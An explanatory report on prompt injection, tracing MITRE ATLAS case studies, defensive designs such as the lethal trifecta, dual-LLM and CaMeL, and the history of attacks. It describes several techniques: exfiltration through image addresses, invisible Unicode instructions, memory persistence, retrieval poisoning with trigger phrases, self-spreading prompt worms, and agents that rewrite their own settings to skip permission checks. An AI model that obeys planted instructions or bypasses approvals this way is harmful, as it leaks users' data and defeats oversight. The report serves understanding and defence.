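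Five of the vendors' 36 entries are open to dispute. In three of them, Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky tested their own detectors. The fourth is the joint team's calendar attack on Gemini, which MITRE credits to SafeBreach alone, and the fifth is joint research by the vendor Pillar Security and Fujitsu. Without these five, vendors would still have 31 entries, well ahead of everyone else. One of the universities' four entries is also open to dispute, because MITRE lists Greshake's attack on Bing Chat under Saarland University and omits the company that two members of his team also named as an affiliation.

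The vendors' total comes from many firms, none of which has more than three entries under its own name. Microsoft has eight, more than any other organisation, and Rehberger is second with five. Microsoft also helped to create ATLAS, so its endorsement in MITRE's fact sheet, which calls the framework the "de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals, is praise from a partner.

Universities may have so few entries partly because the collection was meant for attacks outside the laboratory. The *Case Studies Page* of the project that became ATLAS contrasted its examples with earlier attacks in "controlled academic settings". A method that works only in a laboratory fits NIST's taxonomy better. Academic work can also take a long time to enter the collection. Researchers at three universities in China and Australia found 20 flaws in 11 toolkits for building LLM applications, each of which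 let an attacker run code. Their paper appeared online in September 2023, but MITRE did not add the case study until March 2026.

EchoLeak was also added only about a year after Aim Security published it, so delays are not limited to academic work. The fastest additions concern OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. MITRE added four case studies about it on 6 February 2026, within two weeks of the earliest finding and three days after HiddenLayer published its own. Two came from vendors and two from the independent researcher Jamieson O'Reilly. In one of these, O'Reilly uploaded an add-on with a hidden but harmless payload to OpenClaw's public registry, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE's editors seem to have moved fast because the product was in the news, regardless of who did the research.

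### Incidents and demonstrations

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes the 42 case studies in the November 2025 release as "real-world". MITRE now labels only 11 of them as incidents. The rest are exercises, in which researchers carried out the attack themselves, sometimes against a system they had built for the purpose. Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 release, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises.

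The word "incident" also covers events other than break-ins by criminals. In one of the 18, researchers from the security firm spiderSilk got into a misconfigured source code repository at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. In another, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. A third is Anthropic's report that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

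The damage varies just as much. One man wore wigs to match photographs on forged licences, got past the identity checks of the company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The intruder who put destructive instructions for an AI agent into Amazon's Q extension made a syntax error, and Amazon says the code never ran. Check Point found malware containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI malware scanners, but the injection failed on every model the company tried.

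About half of the 50 exercises in ATLAS rely on some form of prompt injection, but none of its 18 incidents involves an attacker stealing a victim's data with planted text. The KEV catalogue has the same gap, but ATLAS does not require a CVE number and readily includes hosted assistants. Its gap is therefore somewhat better evidence that such crime was still uncommon, or at least rarely noticed, in mid-2026.

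Since September 2025 MITRE has also given each technique a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Under these definitions, a vendor or independent researcher can raise a technique from feasible to demonstrated by showing that an academic method works on a realistic product, much as Trail of Bits did with image scaling.

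The levels apply to techniques in general, so they don't show whether a particular product is secure. They also don't measure how dangerous a technique is. For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has the highest level, but it means collecting models, datasets or code that are already public, which many people do for legitimate reasons. Under MITRE's definition, a single incident is enough for the highest level, so a technique that attackers tried once can have the same level as one they use every day.

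### What vendors contribute to the techniques

A vendor has broader influence when it writes a technique than when it supplies a case study, because techniques set the terms other people use to describe attacks. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including some for attacks on AI agents that MITRE and Zenity developed together. The additions include poisoning an agent's memory, finding out what tools and documents it can use, and sending data out through one of those tools.

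In June 2025, researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had made. They used prompts to make it reveal its tools and sources of information, then got it to retrieve customer records and email them out. MITRE added this attack as a case study in November 2025. Zenity had also helped to write the agent techniques that the case study illustrates, and it sold a product that watches for that kind of behaviour.

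The techniques have value beyond advertising. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the problem that Zenity found, and other people have carried out attacks that fit the new descriptions, including Rehberger, whose attack on ChatGPT's memory entered ATLAS in the same month. Buyers still have reason to be careful when a vendor claims that its product covers the agent techniques in ATLAS, because a company that helped write the list is likely to score well against it.

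HiddenLayer took part in Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024 so that its members could help expand ATLAS. When it announced the early results, MITRE (2024) used the example of HiddenLayer researchers hiding ransomware inside an open-source image recognition model. HiddenLayer's guide to ATLAS says that the list of techniques will grow as attacks are "discovered in the wild by threat researchers like HiddenLayer's SAI Team", but the company's two case studies in ATLAS, on Claude and OpenClaw, are demonstrations.

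Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in the phase of Secure AI that ended in April 2026, and HiddenLayer is not among them. That phase helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Four of the 16 are primarily security companies: AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet. Five are banks, which buy security products, and none is a university. MITRE does not name any of the four security companies as the source of a case study, so membership does not seem to lead to that kind of credit. Members do have a say in the techniques, but these don't credit a source, so their origins are harder to trace.

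Vendors can also use a framework in their marketing without having written any of it. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* includes an advertisement for the company's threat report within its explanation. Trend Micro announced its case study, AML.CS0028, in a post that also promoted its security platform. The company called the contribution "both rare and highly impactful" because MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. The number of accepted case studies more than doubled over roughly the next 15 months.

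Trend Micro's research was useful in itself. The company found more than 8,000 private container registries, which are stores of packaged software, open to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and they held more than 1,000 different AI models. MITRE's summary lists what an intruder could do with that access, including replacing a model with a tampered version, but records no case of anyone doing so. Trend Micro described the study as the first in ATLAS to document a cloud and container-based attack path against AI infrastructure. MITRE had added ShadowRay, a real campaign against clusters of AI servers, a month earlier, so the claim holds only for attacks that involve containers.

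Vendors have a good answer to the charge that they write the rules for their own benefit, which is that they monitor customers' systems and see attacks that nobody else would. The case studies partly support this, since vendors reported nine of the 18 incidents, while universities and independent researchers reported none. Sysdig, for example, used cloud logs to show how thieves with stolen passwords ran up bills on other people's AI accounts, and Norton's research group found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. A university would need a company's cooperation to do the same research.

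MITRE's review is a further safeguard, but it covers only the work that people submit. The argument about privileged access applies to only a quarter of the vendors' case studies. The other 27 are demonstrations, and most required little more than a product account and time to experiment. Rehberger, who has no customers' systems to monitor, has five demonstrations in ATLAS.

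## Names, design rules and defences that others adopted

Researchers can change how companies build AI products without reporting a flaw in any of them, for example by naming a danger well or proposing a safer way to build an assistant. This work gets no patch, CVE number or ATLAS entry, so the evidence of its influence is in other people's writing, especially the documents in which product makers explain their designs. Many of the clearest cases trace back to Simon Willison, who also coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022.

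### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an AI agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, take in content that an attacker could have written, and send information to the outside world. EchoLeak, for example, depended on all three abilities.

Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, illustrates this with an attack that the security vendor Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets an agent work with a programmer's public and private code repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant posted a test issue complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for a chapter about the author, based on everything in the author's other repositories. The agent responded with a public pull request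 (a proposed change to the code) that described the private repositories, including one with plans for a move to South America.

Removing any one of the three abilities would have stopped the leak. If the agent had been able to open only public repositories, it would have had no private data to leak. If it had ignored issues from strangers, it would not have read the instructions. If it had been unable to post publicly, the private details would have stayed with the user.

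The third ability is usually the easiest to remove, since few people want an assistant that cannot read their data or anything from outside. Removing it completely is harder, as a hole that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-reading tool shows. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the tool could open only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so Claude could not build an address out of stolen data. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul made a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

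The rule covers only theft. An agent that cannot send anything out may still delete a user's files if planted text tells it to.

Little in the trifecta was technically new. Willison (2023) had already warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* against giving an assistant both sensitive data and the freedom to contact any web address. In the later post, he gave much the same advice a memorable name. He had learned from "prompt injection" that people guess what a term means instead of looking it up, and many had guessed that it meant jailbreaking. Nobody can guess the three parts of a "lethal trifecta", so he hoped that people would search for his explanation.

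The Economist used Willison's term "lethal trifecta" in two articles within a week in September 2025, and SC Media's *How the ‘Lethal Trifecta’ sets the conditions for stealing data on command*, a commentary for security professionals, credits him with it. The second Economist article departed from his advice by recommending that AI engineers build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust their iron. Willison objected that redundancy does not suit security, because an attacker keeps trying until something works, so a defence that stops 99% of attacks still fails.

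He makes the same objection to the "guardrail" products that many security vendors sell to detect planted instructions. These vendors have little to gain from advising customers to disconnect a tool instead, which may be one reason this advice came from someone who sells no such product.

### The dual-model design and CaMeL

Willison's 2023 post also proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models, so that the assistant keeps most of its abilities. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

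Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label and sends a command to summarise VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it cannot reach the privileged model, which has the power to send or delete things. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's answer only if software can check it, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories.

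Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection. A distorted summary might also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. Even so, the security vendor Protect AI recommended the post to its readers three weeks later in *A Tale of Two LLMs* (2023).

In 2025 a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich turned the idea into a working system called CaMeL. Their paper, which Willison (2025) quotes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits him by name and explains why his design is not enough. In its example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with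 them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never reads the planted text, will then follow its original plan but send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from a value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might send the document immediately to an address the user already trusts, but ask for approval if the address came from the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, traces this tagging to research on information flow from 1977 onwards, so CaMeL draws as much on older computer security research as on Willison's ideas.

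The CaMeL team tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data, and recorded two successful injections. Neither was a clear failure, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). One was a payment the agent made on instructions in a document, which CaMeL does not try to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted that as an attack. In reruns for the same paper with one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the policy checks were off, and none did when they were on.

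This protection makes agents much less useful. In the test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. All three teams had their own defences to promote, and SecureClaw's team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, but they agree that CaMeL blocks attacks well and hinders ordinary work.

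One reason is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. The problem is worse for an agent that operates a computer, because the plan has to allow for many possible screens. In the experiments in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), most of the cost of plain CaMeL came from the planning model, which produced about three times as much output as the quarantined model.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no extra security policies. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database and returned the text to a coordinating agent, which treated it as untrusted. But the coordinator put a summary of the text into a request to a third agent. The third agent took the whole request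 as a command from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents in separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Even the 0.2% matters because CaMeL was meant to guarantee protection.

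### Six design patterns

Two months after CaMeL, a larger group set out simpler options for developers. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, included university researchers from ETH Zurich and EPFL, staff from Google and IBM, and two people from the vendor Invariant Labs. Another co-author did his part while at Lakera, also a security vendor. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they ask what narrower agents can do. Their common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns:

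- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text can change the wording of an email but cannot add a second email.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns something that software can check, such as yes or no.
- **Dual LLM:** Willison's privileged and quarantined models.
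- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes the user's request from the model's context before the model replies, so a customer cannot talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

Willison's influence extends beyond the dual-model pattern they credit to him. They call map-reduce a special case of that pattern, and code-then-execute the same idea taken to its limit. They also apply the patterns to ten imagined products, including an email assistant, a CV-screening tool and a medical chatbot. According to a count made for this report from their summary table, the dual-model pattern suits five of the ten products, and no other pattern suits more than three.

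The patterns do not prevent every attack. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around the plan-then-execute pattern in which the attacker plants an instruction to act later, for instance when the user says thanks. By then the agent is handling a new message, and the instruction is already in its context.

### What product makers took up

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's trifecta into a rule for developers. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Meta credits both the trifecta and a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, as inspirations. Because the third property includes the ability to change things, Meta's rule also covers destructive actions, which Willison's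 leaves out.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The developer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions.

Human approval may be the weakest part of the rule. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta itself notes that users might blindly confirm a warning. Anthropic has since published figures from a study of 1,053 paid developers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request for permission. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for "auto mode", a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that spares users most of these requests. It calculated that auto mode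 would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions.

Anthropic also commissioned tests from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". He adopted Willison's name for the problem but not his solution, because a coding agent in auto mode can still have all three abilities. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package specified in a project's own instructions.

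Google borrowed from the dual-model design when it gave Chrome an agent that can browse for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that vetoes actions unrelated to the user's goal. It receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Parker writes that this was "inspired partially by the dual-LLM pattern as well as CaMeL research". The resemblance is only partial because the planning model in Willison's design never reads untrusted text, whereas Chrome's planner regularly reads web pages and Google relies on the second model, among other safeguards, to catch any bad actions that result.

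### "LLM scope violation" and "AI kill chain"

Aim Security coined the term "LLM scope violation" when it published EchoLeak, an attack in which an outsider's email made Copilot use information from elsewhere in its context, such as internal documents that the sender had no right to see. In a post about Ravia's report, Willison replied that this was the familiar failure to keep trusted and untrusted text apart and did not need a new name. He was right that the weakness was known, but the term usefully describes what a safeguard has to enforce, which is that text from outside should not decide what happens to data from inside.

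Willison notes that the trifecta inspired Rehberger's "AI kill chain", which has three steps: a prompt injection, a confused deputy and automatic tool use. "Confused deputy" and "kill chain" are established security terms, the first for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority and the second for the stages of an intrusion. Rehberger's contribution was to stress the automatic step. Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, but in several of his August 2025 attacks the agent first rewrote its own settings so that it no longer had to ask.

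Brodt and colleagues based their seven-stage kill chain on the same older model of intrusions as Rehberger, so the shared name does not show that they took the idea from him.

Meta's rule and Parker's account of Chrome both credit ideas of Willison's, but neither uses the terms "LLM scope violation" or "AI kill chain". Two documents are a small sample, but a plausible reason for the difference is that developers can apply Willison's ideas directly, by removing one of the trifecta's abilities or building the dual-model design, while Aim's and Rehberger's terms mainly describe what an attacker does.

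### Whether such influence can be measured

Similar advice in another document doesn't prove Willison's influence, which may be impossible to measure reliably. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that combining access to sensitive data with external sending "creates a disclosure path", and advises companies to test such combinations. It cites NIST, OWASP, MITRE and Google but does not mention Willison or the trifecta. Microsoft's guidance (2026) describes an attack in which every step is legitimate by itself and the weakness lies in the trust between connected systems. Either company could have reached these conclusions from long-standing security principles.

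ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode poses the same difficulty. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it as a way to cut off one part of the trifecta. But OpenAI had been trying to stop leaks through images since 2023, two years before he coined the name, and may not have needed his prompting.

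Counting only explicit credit is the best reply to the sceptic, because anyone can check it by reading the document. Meta and Google both credited ideas from Willison, an outside blogger, though neither had to. This credit does not prove that the product would have turned out differently without him. CaMeL is stronger evidence, because the paper identifies a particular design, demonstrates what is wrong with it and presents a fix. Peters-Gill and colleagues independently describe CaMeL as a version of Willison's pattern.

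Explicit credit is more likely to understate influence than to exaggerate it, because companies drop the credit as an idea becomes familiar. In August 2026, eight months after Parker's post, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) introduced the User Alignment Critic to Chrome's business customers as "partially inspired by Google DeepMind's CaMeL research". The newer post did not mention the dual-model pattern, so someone who read only that post would trace the idea no further than Google's own laboratory.

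## Who first found prompt injection and the attacks built on it

Companies and reporters often call a finding "the first" of its kind without saying in what sense. A type of flaw can have at least four firsts. The first private report is the earliest dated message to a product's maker about the flaw. The first public demonstration is the earliest published working example, even if it works only on a test application the finder built. The first name is the earliest use of the term that became standard. The first proof against a deployed product is the earliest published successful attack on a product people were already using.

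Different people often hold these firsts, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Anyone can check the date of a paper or blog post, but outsiders learn of a private report only if the sender or the recipient later publishes it. Someone may also have found any of these flaws earlier and told no one.

### Preamble's report to OpenAI

Preamble, a security vendor founded in Pittsburgh in 2021, says it found prompt injection in early May 2022 while testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, describes the tests in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). In one test, the team gave the model a list of sentences to mark true or false, then added a line telling it to ignore its instructions and mark a sentence about a banana false, which it did.

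Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May, received an acknowledgement within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. An earlier version of Preamble's page also lists a message of 19 May about ways to reduce the risk. The company made this public on 22 September, about ten days after others had made the flaw widely known.

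Preamble posted the emails as images, which readers cannot authenticate. A 2022 preprint by Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, is better evidence. It describes the attack and mentions a report to the OpenAI team responsible for GPT-3's public test page. It does not date that report, but Branch and colleagues submitted the preprint on 5 September 2022, before the flaw was famous enough for anyone to gain much by claiming it. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble, including Jonathan Cefalu, who says he made the discovery.

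Preamble (2024) says it filed a provisional patent application in May 2022. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists a US patent on mitigating prompt injection, granted on 15 October 2024, with McHugh among the inventors. The patent office records when it receives an application, so readers could check the filing date without relying on Preamble.

Endorsements from two other security specialists are weaker evidence, because both probably relied on what Preamble had already published. Cefalu set out his claim on 23 September in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. Schneier later updated *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022) with a link to "the researcher who discovered the problem". *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security firm NCC Group, also credits Cefalu with the May report.

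*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the flaw was "initially reported as command execution". This slightly supports the May date, since McHugh says he called the flaw "command injection" in the patent application, though the centre may have got its account from Preamble too. The preprint and the patent filing together make the May date likely.

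### September 2022

Hezekiah Branch and his co-authors should get credit for the first public demonstration of prompt injection. Their preprint came out about a week before Riley Goodside, the data scientist most accounts credit, posted examples on Twitter. The preprint was joint work. Branch, then at Tufts University, designed and ran the experiments, and his co-authors at Preamble supplied the idea.

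Branch's team wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify something, then added a sentence telling it to ignore those instructions and give a wrong answer. In the GPT-3 example they show, the model assigned the wrong answer a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one. The attack also worked on three older models that fill in a missing word, succeeding 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% on RoBERTa and ALBERT.

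McHugh now argues that prompt injection became possible only when OpenAI began training models to follow instructions, in work it released in January 2022. The results from the three older models, which had no such training, seem to contradict him, but a model that fills in blanks may copy a word it has just seen without following an instruction. Only the GPT-3 result clearly shows prompt injection.

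Few developers would have realised that the preprint concerned them. It calls the attack an "adversarial example", the usual academic term for an input altered to fool a model, and much of it examines whether standard measures of text similarity would detect the changed answers.

Goodside's version was much easier to grasp. He told GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a joke instead. GPT-3 printed the joke, even when Goodside warned it beforehand that the text might contain tricks. His posts date from 11 or 12 September, depending on the time zone.

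Willison (2022) named the attack on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. He explained that developers were building products by joining their own instructions to text from users, so a user could take over the product or make it reveal its instructions.

Pranksters on Twitter proved him right within three days. A recruitment startup had released a bot that used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work, and The Decoder reproduces a reply of 15 September in which the bot revealed its instructions. Another user got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database lists the episode, which is the earliest known demonstration of prompt injection against a deployed product.

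Even people who know of Preamble's claim tend to date the flaw from September 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Schneier wrote with Brodt and two others, states that prompt injection emerged as a security concern that month, although Schneier had earlier linked to Cefalu as its discoverer.

### What Preamble's silence cost and saved

Preamble kept the attack private for 125 days after emailing OpenAI, until the preprint appeared. McHugh says the company withheld the details because the attack was so simple and effective. GPT-3 still followed planted instructions in September, so the delay had not led to a fix.

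More time would probably not have helped. Preamble had proposed marking each piece of text as trusted or untrusted so that the model would follow only trusted instructions. In his comment on Schneier's blog, Cefalu called this a "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a computer design that keeps programs and data in separate memories. Willison wanted something similar, with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable to the attack. By April 2023 Willison thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing language models.

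Keeping the flaw secret prevented little harm because attackers had little to steal. GPT-3 had no access to anyone's email or files, and McHugh himself writes that the flaw was not then a critical threat to customers. When the flaw became public, the immediate result was that people got a Twitter bot to post rude messages.

The four-month delay also did only modest harm to the public. Developers built on GPT-3 without knowing of the danger, and other researchers lost time they could have spent studying it. But the warning came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and so before most of the products the flaw now affects.

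Preamble lost the most, because others named the attack and got most of the credit. It did get a patent, and said in a press release that the patent gave it exclusive rights to mitigate prompt injection. But a patent covers only the methods in its claims, so other companies can still defend their products with other methods.

### Indirect prompt injection

In February 2023 Greshake and five co-authors described indirect prompt injection. Earlier attacks on the remote-work bot were similar, because the bot read strangers' tweets, but the attackers addressed the bot directly and did not harm other users.

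The team started when there were few suitable products to attack, so they built a mock assistant that could search, read web pages, handle email and keep notes, and fed it prepared content. They set the model's randomness to zero so that others could repeat the results.

The May 2023 revision of their paper reports tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a deployed product that could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in a page stored on their own computer so they didn't have to put an attack on the public web. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted the same text from a page.

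In one test, Bing Chat was given hidden instructions to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played the user and asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link with a "code" based on the name and urged the user to click. The attacker had specified only the goal, and the model generated its side of the conversation.

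An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was much less successful. Instructions in a software package could influence the code Copilot suggested in small examples, but they worked far less well in larger programs.

Many later attacks changed only where the text is hidden, as in MCP tool poisoning, which puts it in the description of a tool.

### Data theft through images

Greshake's team stole data through links and search queries. Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found that he could steal it through an image, without a click, because ChatGPT displayed images from any web address. The earliest firm date for the publication of Samoilenko's method is 14 April 2023, when Willison wrote about it.

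Samoilenko's attack begins when someone copies text from the attacker's website. A script on the page secretly adds instructions to the copied text. If the person pastes it into ChatGPT without looking closely, the instructions tell the model to end its answers with a transparent image one pixel wide, whose address contains part of the conversation.

Samoilenko acknowledged that the same prompt worked only some of the time, and that he could easily steal a user's earlier messages or code but found passwords very difficult to get. He cited Greshake's paper under its original title. The May revision of that paper describes a "recent exploit" based on copied text, apparently Samoilenko's.

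Johann Rehberger found the same weakness independently. In *ChatGPT Plugins* he dates Samoilenko's discovery to the end of March and his own to a few days later. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* also describes the two discoveries as independent. Rehberger made the first known private report, since Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* says OpenAI learned of the problem in early April.

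On 8 April he also reported to Microsoft that text on a web page could make Bing Chat send out data through an image, without the user pasting anything. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that a comment or advertisement on the page would be enough. In his demonstration, the planted text takes control of Bing Chat as soon as the user opens the page and starts chatting. Two exchanges later, Bing Chat produces an image whose address contains a summary of the page and conversation, including any password visible on the page.

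Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. Bing Chat would now load images only from a few Microsoft addresses. Two years later, Aim's researchers got around the same kind of safeguard by sending data through Teams.

Other assistants had similar leaks. Willison recorded one in Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, in January 2024. It used a link instead of an image, and Amazon responded by stopping the assistant from producing any links. He noted another in Google's NotebookLM that April. Both were new instances of a class of attack that was by then more than a year old.

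### Invisible instructions

In January 2024 Goodside showed on Twitter that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in Unicode's invisible tag characters. Each ordinary letter has an invisible counterpart in this set, so a few lines of code can turn a sentence into hidden text. Rehberger later described the same weakness in Amp and Jules.

Rehberger followed within days. He named the technique "ASCII smuggling", the term Brodt and colleagues now use, and published a tool for hiding text in invisible characters and revealing it. He also saw that a model could hide stolen data in its output the same way.

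Academics had used invisible characters before Goodside did. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues used them to make language software produce errors. Goodside used them to carry instructions for a model to follow, which required instruction-following models that hardly existed in 2021.

### Instructions that stay in memory

A planted instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, but Greshake's team used a mock assistant to show how one could last longer. In the first session, planted text made the assistant save part of the attack in its notes. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the note, and the attack started again. The attack only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but a real attacker could have chosen something worse.

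Samoilenko used the term "persistent prompt injection" for instructions that affected every later answer in the same chat. The victim could stop the effect by starting a new chat.

Rehberger was the first to demonstrate the stronger version against a deployed product. His attack, SpAIware, targeted ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had introduced in February 2024. He began reporting it to OpenAI that May and published it in September. A single visit to a hostile page could start a data leak that continued in new chats.

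His attack combined lasting instructions with data theft through images, two ideas that others had published in 2023. He showed that they worked together in a widely used product and that the victim would see almost nothing unusual.

In July 2024, Zhaorun Chen and other university researchers released AgentPoison, a preprint describing an attack on agents that search their records of past tasks for similar examples before acting. The search turns each request and record into a point in a mathematical space and picks the records nearest the request. The attacker adds a few false records, then calculates a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty part of the space, where the false records are the nearest. The agent then retrieves those records and copies their bad examples.

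Chen's team succeeded more than 80% of the time on average while poisoning less than 0.1% of the records. But they assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's records and get the trigger phrase into a request. Rehberger only needed a user to ask ChatGPT to read a page. The academic work is more useful for understanding how retrieval can go wrong, and his for judging the danger to someone using ChatGPT in 2024.

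Security vendors began researching prompt injection later. In April 2025, Tenable reported to OpenAI that a link could open ChatGPT with a message already filled in and submitted. The example message in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* tells ChatGPT to answer only "yes" and to save that rule in its memory. Tenable had found a new way to reach the memory, and OpenAI added a protection against automatically submitted messages.

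### Prompts that spread themselves

Greshake's paper also describes the idea of an AI worm. The mock assistant received an email with planted instructions, read the user's address book and forwarded the instructions to the contacts. A contact's assistant could then do the same.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi studied this much more fully in March 2024. They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The attacker looks for a prompt that a model will repeat in its output whenever the prompt appears in its input. If that output becomes another model's input, the prompt can spread further.

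In one version, the worm spreads through an email assistant that stores old messages and consults them when it writes replies. The assistant stores the infected email and later retrieves it while answering somebody else. Its reply then contains both the prompt and private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process repeats. The team tested the worm with three models, including Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4, and also hid the prompt inside an image.

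Cohen, Bitton and Nassi have a good claim to the first detailed study of an AI worm, and they gave theirs a memorable name, but Greshake's team had already demonstrated one. Both teams attacked email assistants they had built themselves, so neither test showed that a worm would work against a deployed product.

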